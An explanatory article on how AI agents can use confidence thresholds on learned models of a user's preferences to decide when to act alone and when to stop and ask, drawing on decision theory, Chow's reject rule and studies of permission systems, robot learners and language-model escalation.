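# When an AI agent should stop and ask: confidence thresholds on learned models of human preferences

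## The agent, its model of the human and the decision to ask

An AI agent is a program that acts on a person's behalf, for example by filing mail, deleting documents, making purchases or changing code. The person will welcome some of these actions and object to others, and the agent can rarely be certain which. If it asked before every step, it would save the person little work. One solution is a confidence threshold. The agent learns from past behaviour to predict what the person would approve, acts alone when its confidence in the prediction reaches the threshold, and otherwise stops to ask. Researchers have used this method since the early 1990s, first for mail and calendars, later for robots, phone permissions and agents that run on large language models.

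Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy the files on a laptop, and the agent considers deleting them one by one. The *state*, written $s$, is everything the agent can observe that bears on a deletion: the file's name, folder and size, when someone last opened it, who else has access, and what the user said at the start. The *proposed action*, $a$, is the step the agent is considering. Whether the agent should ask depends on both. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios on when agents should check with their users, compares two ways of following an instruction to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. The agent can move a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. The file and the user's words are the same in both cases, but a reasonable person might not mind the move to the Trash and still want a say in the permanent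 deletion.

The agent also has a *human model*, a learned predictor of how this particular user would respond. Given $s$ and $a$, the model returns $\hat p(s,a)$, its estimate of the probability that the user would approve. The *overseer* is the person who answers when the agent asks, here the user, and the overseer's answer settles the case. The *threshold* $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the *gate* is the rule that compares the two:

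$$
\text{gate}(s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{act} & \text{if } \hat p(s,a)\ge \tau,\\ \text{ask} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

Asking means sending a *query*, which halts the action until the overseer replies.

An agent with $\tau$ set to 0.95 applies the rule to three files. The first is a thumbnail that a photo program generated. The user has agreed to dozens of similar deletions and $\hat p$ is 0.98, so the agent deletes it. The second is an old draft of a report in a folder that two colleagues share. Its $\hat p$ is 0.80, so the agent asks. The third is a scan of a signed lease, with $\hat p$ at 0.03. The rule as written sends this file to the overseer too, which is a little odd, because the human model puts the probability that the user would refuse at 0.97.

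The oddity arises because $\hat p$, the predicted probability of approval, is easy to confuse with the *confidence score*, the probability that the model's prediction is right. The confidence score is $\hat p$ when the model predicts approval and $1-\hat p$ when it predicts refusal, so the prediction about the lease has a score of 0.97. A designer can add a branch that drops a proposal without asking whenever refusal is this likely. For a tidying agent that does little harm, since the file stays where it is. The *coverage* of the gate, the share of decisions the agent takes without asking, is one in three under the plain rule and two in three with the extra branch.

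Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, designed a system for handling Android apps' constant requests for data such as location and call logs. A classifier predicts whether the user would allow each request and attaches a confidence score. If the score is high enough, the phone grants or denies the request itself; otherwise it asks the user. In data from 131 people, whose phones recorded an average of 32 days of use each, the system matched users' answers about 95% of the time. The usual policy, which asks once per app and data type and reuses that answer from then on, matched them 84% of the time.

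### Where the human model comes from

A human model can learn from demonstrations, which record what the user did in each situation. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes a mail agent and a calendar agent built this way. The mail agent stores every message along with what the user did with it. When a new message arrives, the agent finds the few most similar stored cases (five, say), scores each candidate action by how close its supporting cases are, and picks the action with the highest score. It then computes a confidence level from how much closer the cases supporting that action are than the cases supporting others, and from how many of the five are close at all. This is a sensible measure but not a probability, because the formula doesn't ensure that predictions at 0.9 are right nine times in ten. That property is called calibration, and someone has to check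 it separately.

Approve-or-reject decisions are a second source. The phone study collected them by occasionally showing owners a recent access and asking whether they would have permitted it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to requests by language-model agents to pass personal data to outside tools. The researchers put scenarios to 205 participants, then gave a language model a participant's earlier decisions as examples and combined its output with the decisions of people who had answered similarly. With no history from the individual, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, and between one and four earlier queries improved that by 10.8%. The full system reached 85.1% accuracy overall and 94.4% on its high-confidence predictions. A gate depends on this difference, because a confidence score unrelated to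 accuracy would not help an agent decide when to ask.

The remaining source is comparisons. Here the learner sees pairs of options and which of the two the user picked. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) applies this to whole sequences of events, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building agents, recommends treating a user's choice among several proposals as a preference signal in ordinary interfaces. A common way to fit such data gives each option a hidden utility $u$ and sets

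$$
P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(b))}}.
$$

The formula depends only on the difference between utilities. Adding ten to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons alone rank the options without showing which are acceptable. A user who prefers archiving a folder to deleting it may want neither. Including "leave it alone" as an option fixes this, because preferring deletion to leaving the folder alone is at least close to approving the deletion.

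A model that learns from demonstrations predicts what the user would do, one that learns from approvals predicts what they would approve, and one that learns from comparisons predicts what they would prefer. These predictions often agree, but they can differ. For example, a user may have a four-gigabyte holiday video that nobody has opened in years. They would never delete it by hand, if only because they never get round to tidying. If asked when the disk was full, they would approve the deletion, but given a choice, they would rather move the video to an external drive. The three models would predict "keep", "delete" and "move" respectively, and each could be accurate about what it was trained to predict.

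In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues treat the first two as separate targets for an AI system: what a trusted human would have done, given time to think, and what that human would have approved of. They point out that methods that infer a person's goals from demonstrations tend to assume the person pursues those goals competently, although people are often irrational or ill-informed, and that approval is only as good as the approver's understanding. In their example, a system that writes novels plagiarises one, and a human judge may well not notice. A file agent faces the same problem when its overseer approves deleting a folder called "cache_old" without knowing that it holds the only copy of something.

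For a gate that decides when the agent should ask, the natural target is whether the person would approve the action, since that is what the agent would be asking them. The target should be the answer they would give with time to think. The training data contain the answers people actually gave, on a phone while doing something else, so a model that predicts those answers well has learned the effects of haste as well as people's preferences.

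### Things that resemble the gate

Many agents already run on fixed lists of permitted and forbidden actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and anything neither list covers goes to a human. The lists contain no prediction of what the particular user would say, and they change only when somebody edits them. They combine easily with confidence gates. Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, described a mail agent that checks the user's hard rules first (delete anything with the subject "Make money fast") and uses learned predictions only when no rule applies.

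A classifier that can only allow or block actions does not consult the overseer. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reviews each command that a coding agent wants to run and returns "allow" or "block", with a confidence and a short reason. When the model blocks a command, the coding agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer alternative, but the system does not notify a person. The model also judges only whether the command stays within the task and does no harm, so it could allow a harmless, in-scope deletion that this user would have refused.

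Of the related methods, active learning looks most like a gate, because in both a program picks out uncertain cases and asks a human about them, but the purposes differ. An active learner asks for the labels that will improve its model most, and it may ask about a case that nobody has to decide, even one it has made up. A gate makes the agent ask because a decision is pending. If the case is unlike anything the agent will meet again, the answer teaches it almost nothing, but the query is still worth sending. One request can serve both purposes. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009), robots act on their teacher's reply and also add it to their training data.

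An agent's confidence that it can do a task is different from its confidence that the user wants it done. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents and users share security decisions, lists "confidence-driven escalation" among the triggers for asking, in which the agent turns to a human when its own confidence falls below a threshold. This amounts to a threshold on the agent's model of the human only if the confidence is about what the user wants. An agent can be 99.9% sure that it can delete a file and have no idea whether the user wants it deleted. Pochampally draws a related line between asking for a fact ("which of the two reports do you mean?") and asking for permission, and points out that permission can be missing when every fact is known.

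### Origins

The earliest close precursor is probably the mail and calendar software of Maes and Kozierok, which had two confidence thresholds. The agent suggested an action when its confidence passed the lower threshold, "tell-me", and acted without asking when it passed the higher one, "do-it", listing what it had done in a report. Users set both thresholds for each kind of action and could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse. Below "tell-me" the agent did nothing, which Fleming and Cohen thought was a mistake. Suppose an agent has learned to file messages from David under "David" and messages about the hockey pool under "Hockey", and David writes about the hockey pool. In their example the two folders have nearly equal scores, 2.27 and 2.20, so the older design would probably leave the message for the user to notice. Their version asks the user, provided the value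 of an answer exceeds a "bother threshold" that the user has chosen.

Clouse's *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996) presents the "Ask For Help" framework. As Chernova and Veloso describe it, an agent that learns by trial and error requests advice when its quality estimates for all available actions are about equal. The agent relies only on these estimates and has no model of the human. Robotics researchers of the 2000s moved closer to the present scheme by having robots learn from a human teacher's demonstrations. In Grollman and Jenkins's Dogged Learning (2007), the robot showed its teacher how certain it was about each part of a task, and the teacher decided whether to demonstrate more.

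In MIRI's 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues restated the problem with much higher stakes in mind. They call it *inductive ambiguity identification*, which means training a system to detect cases whose correct label its training data leave open, and to query the user about only those cases. They illustrate it with an old parable about a neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had only learned brightness, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. They want a classifier that can recognise that its data contain no Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and ask. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI talk on the same agenda, gives the example of a cat detector that has seen only house cats and dogs and is then shown a wild cat.

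This is harder than the hockey-pool case, where the conflict was visible in the stored examples. If every file the user ever agreed to delete was both old and machine-generated, the record fits "delete old files" and "delete generated files" equally well, without any conflicting examples. A model that has learned to use age will give a high score to an old file that the user wrote by hand. The agenda also aims for guarantees of the form "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", which none of the earlier agents attempted.

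### Acting too freely and asking too much

A gate can fail by acting when it should have asked or by asking when it didn't need to. Pochampally calls these failures *under-intervention* and *over-intervention* and measured both in ten language models, using the majority view of three annotators as the reference. The models acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where the annotators would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where the annotators would have acted. The models had no record of any particular user to learn from. The annotators were unanimous on only 79 of the 149 scenarios that had a majority label, which is a reason to model one person rather than people in general.

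Unneeded queries waste time. Wijesekera and colleagues also warn that people who get too many prompts, or prompts about trivial things, become habituated and pay less attention when a serious one arrives. Even a system that makes most decisions itself can prompt too often when decisions come fast. They calculated that an earlier proposal for phones, which left 10% of permission decisions to the user, would have produced a prompt every three minutes.

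For a given human model, raising the threshold $\tau$ can turn actions into queries but never queries into actions. If the overseer answers carefully, raising it can therefore only reduce wrongful deletions and only increase interruptions. Reducing both requires a better human model.

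## Where to set the threshold

A threshold of 0.95 lets the tidying agent delete a file when there is a one-in-twenty chance that the user would object. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much worse an unwanted deletion is for the user than being asked a question. Once someone has put numbers on both, a short calculation gives the threshold.

Suppose a query costs the user $c$, an unwanted action loses $L$ and a wanted one gains $b$, all in the same unit, say minutes of the user's time. Let $p$ be the probability that the user would approve. For now, assume that the human model's estimate of $p$ is calibrated and that the overseer always gives the right answer. The agent's three options have these expected values:

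$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{act:}\quad & pb-(1-p)L\\
\text{ask:}\quad & pb-c\\
\text{refrain:}\quad & 0
\end{aligned}
$$

An agent that asks still gains $b$ whenever the user approves, and the query costs $c$ whatever the answer. Acting therefore beats asking when $(1-p)L<c$, and asking beats refraining when $pb>c$. Rearranged, these conditions give an upper and a lower threshold:

$$
\text{act if } p>1-\frac{c}{L},\qquad \text{refrain if } p<\frac{c}{b},\qquad \text{otherwise ask.}
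$$

With $c=1$, $b=10$ and $L=20$, the agent should refrain when $p$ is below 0.10, ask when it is between 0.10 and 0.95, and act when it is above 0.95. Deleting the generated thumbnail, at 0.98, has an expected loss of $0.02\times 20=0.4$, which is less than $c$, so the agent deletes it. Deleting the draft in the shared folder, at 0.80, has an expected loss of 4, so the agent asks. For the signed lease, at 0.03, asking would gain only $0.03\times 10=0.3$ on average, which is also less than $c$, so the agent leaves the file alone without asking.

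The benefit $b$ doesn't appear in the upper threshold because the user gets a wanted deletion whether the agent acts or asks. $L$ doesn't appear in the lower threshold because a perfect overseer stops every unwanted deletion. Real overseers approve some unwanted deletions by mistake, so asking is worth less than the formula implies.

As questions become more disruptive, the range of confidence in which the agent should ask narrows at both ends. With $c=5$, perhaps because the user is giving a presentation, the range is 0.50 to 0.75. At about $c=6.7$ it disappears, and the agent does best to act above 0.67 and refrain below.

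Doctors face the same choice when they can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for them. Ordering a test corresponds to asking the overseer, and the formulas include the test's risks and unreliability. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz applied the idea to software with LookOut, a scheduling assistant from 1999. LookOut reads an email, estimates the probability that the user wants to make an appointment, and then does nothing, asks, or opens the calendar and fills in its best guess. Horvitz plotted the expected utility of each option as a straight line against that probability. The thresholds lie where the lines cross, and they change with the circumstances. For example, an unwanted pop-up does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, so LookOut should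 then need a higher probability before acting.

### Different losses, different thresholds

Suppose the file is the only copy of a family's photographs and $L$ is 1,000. The upper threshold moves to $1-1/1{,}000=0.999$, while the lower one stays at 0.10. If the agent instead moves the file to the Trash, $L$ might be 2, the time it takes to notice the mistake and restore the file. The agent can then act whenever its confidence is above 0.50.

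No single threshold suits all these actions. With a threshold of 0.95 for every action, the agent would delete the photographs with $p$ at 0.96, accepting an expected loss of 40 to avoid a loss of 1 from asking. With a threshold of 0.999, it would ask about the thumbnail, accepting a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.4, and it would do the same for a large part of the disk. Maes and Kozierok's agents partly allowed for this by letting users require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse. A more general solution is to estimate $L$ for each proposed action and have the gate compare $(1-p)L$ with $c$.

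Very high thresholds are also hard to check. To be 95% sure that predictions with a confidence score of 0.999 are wrong no more than once in a thousand, a designer needs to check about 3,000 of them and find no errors. Few people will ever make that many decisions about deleting irreplaceable files.

### Chow's rule and the price of fewer errors

Much of this reasoning comes from work on pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for when a system should decline to classify an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version of this rule. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$, the system should answer "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above $1-c$, answer "negative" when it is below $c$, and otherwise reject the input.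 With $c=0.2$, it rejects inputs with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8.

The gate for deletions uses the same rule with unequal penalties for the two errors. Compared with an agent that always knew the user's answer, acting loses $(1-p)L$ on average, refraining loses $pb$, and asking loses $c$. Setting $L=b=1$ gives Chow's version. The 2020 paper also points out that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. With $c=0.2$, the agent acts whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above the threshold of 0.8. A gate's model of human preferences therefore has to be accurate mainly near the thresholds. This is much harder when $L$ is 1,000, because the model must distinguish 0.998 from 0.9995.

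Chow also worked out how errors and rejections trade off. If a designer raises the threshold slightly from $t$, the files that switch from "delete" to "ask" all have approval probabilities close to $t$, so a share $1-t$ of them would have been mistakes. Near 0.80, a hundred extra queries prevent about 20 unwanted deletions. Near 0.95 they prevent 5, and near 0.999 it takes a thousand queries to prevent one. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) also concludes from Chow's result that rejecting more cases prevents many errors at first and fewer as the error rate falls. The best threshold is where the total loss from the queries needed to prevent one mistake equals the loss from the mistake. At 0.95 that takes 20 queries, with a total loss of 20, the value of $L$.

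To see the trade-off across a whole disk, suppose an agent with calibrated scores considers 1,000 files. Of these, 400 have $p=0.99$, 300 have 0.96, 200 have 0.90 and 100 have 0.70. The totals below count each query as 1 and each unwanted deletion as $L$.

| Agent deletes alone when $p$ is at least | Coverage | Unwanted deletions | Error among autonomous decisions | Cost if $L=20$ | Cost if $L=1{,}000$ |
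|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (always asks) | 0% | 0 | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 680 | 4,600 |
| 0.96 | 70% | 16 | 2.3% | 620 | 16,300 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 36 | 4.0% | 820 | 36,100 |
| 0.70 | 100% | 66 | 6.6% | 1,320 | 66,000 |

Plotting the error rate among autonomous decisions against coverage gives a rising curve. The curve is useful for comparing two human models, because the better one makes fewer errors at the same coverage. But a designer can't choose an operating point from the curve alone, because the best point also depends on $L$. With $L=20$ it is 70% coverage, as the threshold of 0.95 implies, and with $L=1{,}000$ the agent should ask about everything. The curve also weights all errors equally, so losing sixteen thumbnails looks the same as losing sixteen tax records.

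### What an answer teaches

The calculation so far assumes each answer settles one file. Suppose instead that a folder holds 40 exports from the same program and the user minds losing either all of them or none. If $p$ is 0.96, the expected loss on one file is 0.8, less than the query cost of 1, so the agent deletes it. It does the same for the other 39, for a total expected loss of 32. A single question at the start would have settled all 40.

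The lower threshold has a similar problem. If $p$ is 0.05, asking about one file has an expected benefit of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, so the agent leaves the file alone without asking, even though asking once about all 40 files would have an expected benefit of 20. The agent may keep doing this indefinitely, because users seldom comment on a file that hasn't moved.

Kapoor and Horvitz (2007), in *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling*, studied this problem with BusyBody, a program that learns how costly it is to interrupt a computer user, and does so partly by interrupting. In *On Discarding, Caching, and Recalling Samples in Active Learning* (2012) they give the value of a query as

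$$
k\,\Delta-C,
$$

where $k$ is the number of cases still to come, $\Delta$ is the average reduction in error cost per case that the answer would bring, and $C$ is the cost of asking. To estimate $\Delta$, the program works out how its classifier would change under each possible answer, computes the expected cost of errors on a store of recent cases, and weights the results by how likely each answer is.

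BusyBody is purely an active learner, but a gate can add $k\Delta$ to what is at stake in the present case. If the agent would learn nothing by acting or refraining without asking, the upper threshold rises to $1-(c-k\Delta)/L$ and the lower one falls to $(c-k\Delta)/b$. Since $k$ is largest at first, the agent should ask a lot when it is new and less later. A rule that counts only the present case therefore asks too little early on. The formula simplifies by assuming that future cases will resemble recent ones and by valuing one query at a time.

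*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead plans queries over a whole sequence of tasks. Its robot packs objects into bins and can ask a person to teach it a skill, state a preference or do the task. Before asking for a preference, the robot calculates the cost of the remaining tasks under each possible answer. It asks only when the average saving would cover the cost of the question. The total cost of the interactions was 12% to 20% lower than with the best alternative method in simulation, and 23% lower on a physical robot. However, the planner needs a list of upcoming tasks, which a tidying agent often can't get.

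The value of an answer also depends on whether it could change what the agent does. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), 22 people supervised a simulated car that occasionally asked which of two manoeuvres they preferred. One version asked when the expected value of the answer passed a threshold, and another asked whenever its estimates were very uncertain. People rated the first version 5.32 on a seven-point scale for asking at important moments, and the second 4.00. The second also repeated the same question on consecutive steps about 8.5 times on average, while the first never did.

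### Waiting for more evidence

An agent can also ask too early, before it has looked at evidence that would cost it almost nothing. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analysed this for a small language model that can hand its task to a stronger one while it is still writing an answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), the system updates $B_t$, the estimated probability that the small model's finished answer will be right. Each further token costs $\kappa$, handing over costs $\gamma$, a wrong final answer costs $L$, and the stronger model is right with probability $q$. A *myopic* rule, one that looks no further than the present choice, compares handing over now with finishing the answer alone. If the answer has $T$ tokens, this rule hands over when

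$$
B_t<q-\frac{\gamma}{L}+\frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}.
$$

On the last token the final term is zero, so if the helper is always right, the threshold is $1-\gamma/L$, the same formula as for the file agent.

The myopic rule leaves out the option of writing one more token before deciding, which is valuable when tokens are cheap and informative. Shaikh computed the optimal rule by working backwards from the last token, and compared the two rules in a simulation with answers of 40 tokens, $L=1$, $\kappa=0.002$, $\gamma=0.15$ and $q=0.9$. The small model was right 60% of the time, below the myopic rule's starting threshold of 0.828, so the system handed over 62% of tasks at the first token and 68% overall. The optimal threshold starts at 0.02, rises slowly to 0.08, and jumps to 0.75 at the last token, when waiting can no longer help. Under the optimal rule, the system handed over 40% of tasks and its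 final accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 93.4% under the myopic rule, at a lower running cost.

The gap between the two thresholds is large, but a constant threshold gets most of the benefit of the full optimal schedule. Tuned to the same running cost, it reached 95.8%. The schedule's shape also depends heavily on the costs. When Shaikh made each token ten times as expensive, the optimal threshold was close to 1 for the first half of the answer, fell to about 0.20 near the end and then rose again.

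In the test on real models, a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand over to one with 7 billion on 257 short programming tasks. The small model alone solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the system handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and solved 74.7%. It generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone because it abandoned failing answers early. Letting the small model finish every answer before deciding gave about the same accuracy but took 41% more tokens than the small model alone. This supports handing over partway through, but Shaikh did not run the optimal schedule on real models, so the evidence for the gap between the myopic and optimal thresholds comes only from the simulation.

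The helper in these experiments is another model, and the system doesn't learn from its answers, so the benefit comes from waiting. A tidying agent can still benefit from waiting. Before it interrupts the user about the shared draft, it can compare the draft with the final report and see when the colleagues last opened it. These checks are quick and delete nothing, but they help only if the resulting estimate is sound. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases in a simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%.

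### The thresholds language models use by default

Many agents built on language models have no explicit gate, so the model itself decides whether to go ahead or check with someone. *Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured the thresholds these decisions imply, using four large sets of records. The model had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a person rated higher, given five of that person's earlier ratings. A fifth set, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, served as a secondary check.

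The researchers tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. None was among the strongest now available. In the first turn, each model read a case and a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for such cases, then made its prediction. In the second, it chose whether to implement the prediction or escalate to a human. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to find the level at which each model escalated half the time, and took this level as the model's implicit threshold.

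The prompt in these runs did not include any costs. The last column gives the ratio of error cost to escalation cost that each threshold implies, $L/c=1/(1-\tau)$, which follows from $\tau=1-c/L$.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied $L/c$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
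| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% comes from extending a fitted line, and means that the model would escalate more than half the time even with a perfect prediction. If nobody has said how bad an error is compared with a question, none of the thresholds below 100% is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would, without deciding to, move from a threshold that implies an error is as bad as eleven questions to one that implies it is as bad as two. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

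The researchers then removed the sentence about accuracy and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for particular types of case ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

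To test whether models could follow a stated cost, the researchers added the sentence "Implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating" to the prompt, which makes the optimal threshold $1-1/4=75\%$. They then measured how often each model's decisions matched that rule. Qwen3.5-9B matched it 62.0% of the time without the sentence, 63.9% with the sentence alone, 61.9% with longer reasoning alone, and 78.8% with both. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 75.8% with the sentence alone, 73.2% with longer reasoning alone, and 87.1% with both. The runs without the sentence are a weak test of competence because the models had no way to know that the ratio was four. The runs with it are a fairer test, and in those runs Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller model, needed to reason before it could use the information.

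Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result exceeds 1. The trained model made the right choice almost every time at cost ratios from 2 to 50, including on the film ratings, which had been left out of training. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the model was right about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the decision is sensitive to that number, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The model had learned to apply the threshold rule to a supplied probability, so a gate also needs a source for that probability.

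DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in the confidence score has the same effect as shifting the threshold. An agent that overstates $p$ by 0.04 and uses a threshold of 0.95 acts whenever the true $p$ is above 0.91. With $L=20$ this is a modest mistake, since the expected loss at 0.91 is 1.8, compared with 1 for a query. With $L=1{,}000$ and a threshold of 0.999, the same bias lets the agent act at 0.959, where the expected loss is 41.

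### When nobody knows the loss

One objection is that nobody knows $L$. Users can't say what a lost draft is worth, and its value may depend on events that haven't happened yet, such as a tax audit. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list the use of fixed, known costs as a limitation of their study.

A designer who chooses a threshold directly is still implicitly choosing a value for $L$. If the score is calibrated, setting $\tau$ to 0.95 means treating an unwanted action as 20 times as bad as a query, and moving it to 0.99 raises that to 100 times. Horvitz made this point about LookOut, which let users enter either their utilities or the two thresholds. The user may not accept the implied value, but stating it as a number of queries makes it easier to judge. People may not be able to say how bad losing a draft would be, but they can probably say whether they would answer twenty questions to save it.

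Another response is to fix the number of queries without specifying costs. Myers and colleagues chose their threshold to produce the number of questions they wanted. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) develops a method that limits the rejection rates and then picks the classifier that best separates the classes, without requiring anyone to state a cost. This is sensible when the overseer's time is the main constraint, but the implied $L$ then depends on which files are on the disk. If the user in the 1,000-file example allows 300 queries, the agent deletes without asking at probabilities of 0.96 and above. If the next disk holds twice as many doubtful files, the same limit forces the agent to act on lower probabilities, even though the user's files are no less valuable.

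An estimate of $L$ also doesn't have to be precise, but guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. Suppose the true value is 20. A designer who assumes 200 sets the threshold at 0.995, and the agent asks some unnecessary questions, each of which wastes at most one query. A designer who assumes 2 sets it at 0.50, and the agent acts on files with an expected loss of up to 10, ten times the loss from asking. Someone unsure of $L$ should therefore guess high, up to the point where the extra questions start to tire the overseer.

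If the loss varies, the threshold depends on its average over the files the user would object to losing. Suppose the loss is 20 for 99 in 100 of these files and 10,000 for the other one, which is the only copy of something valuable. The average is then about 120, and the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.992, almost entirely because of that one file. If a loss is so bad that no finite figure seems adequate, such as one that nobody can undo, the threshold becomes 1 and the agent always asks.

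## Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

A gate that uses only the confidence score treats all doubtful files alike, but a human model can be uncertain for two different reasons. Suppose the tidying agent considers deleting a screenshot. The user has agreed to delete twenty similar screenshots and refused to delete twenty others, so the model returns $\hat p=0.5$. This is an *ambiguous case*, a situation that resembles earlier ones in which the person's choices conflict. The agent then finds a virtual machine's disk image, a kind of file that has never come up before. This is an *unfamiliar case*, a situation far from anything in the training data. The model may return 0.5 here too, but it could just as well return 0.99, because no training data constrains its output for such files.

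Ambiguity therefore tends to lower the confidence score, but unfamiliarity often doesn't, so the agent needs a separate test for unfamiliar cases. Researchers usually call uncertainty *aleatoric* when it comes from conflicting data and *epistemic* when it comes from missing data.

Some of the user's answers are also more informative than others. One more approval decides what happens to one screenshot but barely changes the agent's estimate for the next, while an answer about the disk image gives the agent its first evidence about a whole type of file. In the formula $k\Delta-C$ for the value of a query, $\Delta$ is close to zero for the screenshots and may be large for disk images.

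Some ambiguity comes from what the agent fails to observe. If the user keeps screenshots of receipts and discards the rest, these choices will seem to conflict only if the agent can't read the images. Chernova and Veloso mention this gap between what the teacher and the agent can perceive as one cause of ambiguity, along with noisy sensors and inconsistent teachers.

### Testing for both

Chernova and Veloso built a test for each kind of case into Confidence-Based Autonomy, their method for teaching an agent by demonstration. The agent starts with no data and repeats these steps:

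1. It observes the current state $s$.
2. A classifier, trained to imitate the teacher's past choices, picks an action and returns a confidence $c$.
3. The agent computes $d$, the distance from $s$ to the most similar state in which the teacher has demonstrated an action.
4. If $c>\tau_{\text{conf}}$ and $d<\tau_{\text{dist}}$, the agent acts. Otherwise it pauses and asks for a demonstration.
5. When the teacher responds, the agent adds the state and the teacher's action to its data, retrains the classifier, recomputes both thresholds and carries out the teacher's action.

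At the start $\tau_{\text{conf}}$ is infinite and $\tau_{\text{dist}}$ is zero, so the agent asks about everything. Later, $\tau_{\text{dist}}$ is three times the average distance between a demonstration and its nearest neighbour. The agent keeps observing while it waits for an answer, and if the situation changes to one that passes both tests, it acts without the teacher.

The distance test exists because a classifier can be most confident where it has no data. Chernova and Veloso give the example of data points arranged like a doughnut around an empty middle. Suppose that 30 demonstrations of the same action lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and that the classifier fits a bell curve to them and uses its height as the confidence. At a distance $r$ from the centre, the height is proportional to $e^{-r^2}$, which is 1 at the centre and 0.37 on the circle. The confidence at the centre,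 where there are no demonstrations, is therefore 2.7 times as high as at any demonstration.

Neighbouring points on this circle are 0.21 apart, so $\tau_{\text{dist}}$ is 0.63. The centre is 1.0 from the nearest demonstration, so the agent asks there. With only 12 demonstrations on the same circle, neighbouring points are 0.52 apart and $\tau_{\text{dist}}$ is 1.55, so the agent would act at the centre. The test is therefore weakest when demonstrations are sparse and the agent most needs it.

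The test also depends on which features the agent uses to compute the distance. If it describes each file by type, size and age, a spreadsheet of exported passwords may look almost identical to forty harmless exports that the user has agreed to delete, in which case no threshold on that distance will separate them.

*Ambiguity Detection*, a forum post about classifiers that can answer "I don't know", traces the problem to ordinary two-class classifiers dividing the whole space of possible inputs between the two classes, including the huge parts that contain no data. The post proposes a training penalty on the volume that a classifier assigns to known classes, so that most of the space would count as unknown by default. It reports no experiments, and measuring that volume is intractable for inputs as large as images. A distance threshold has a similar effect and is much easier to compute.

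### Why one confidence threshold is not enough

Previous robot learners with a confidence threshold had used a single value that somebody picked by hand. Chernova and Veloso illustrate three ways in which this goes wrong:

- The threshold is too strict. Two groups of demonstrations are fully separate, so the classifier makes no mistakes, yet 28% of the points fall below the threshold and the agent asks about them for nothing.
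- The threshold is too lax. Two groups overlap, and the agent acts in the overlap, where it is often wrong.
- The groups have different spreads. A threshold that suits a compact group puts 42% of the points in a more scattered group below it.

An agent that makes many kinds of decisions will probably meet all three problems at once, and no single confidence threshold can fix them. With only one threshold, it asks too often about things it has already learned and too rarely about things it hasn't.

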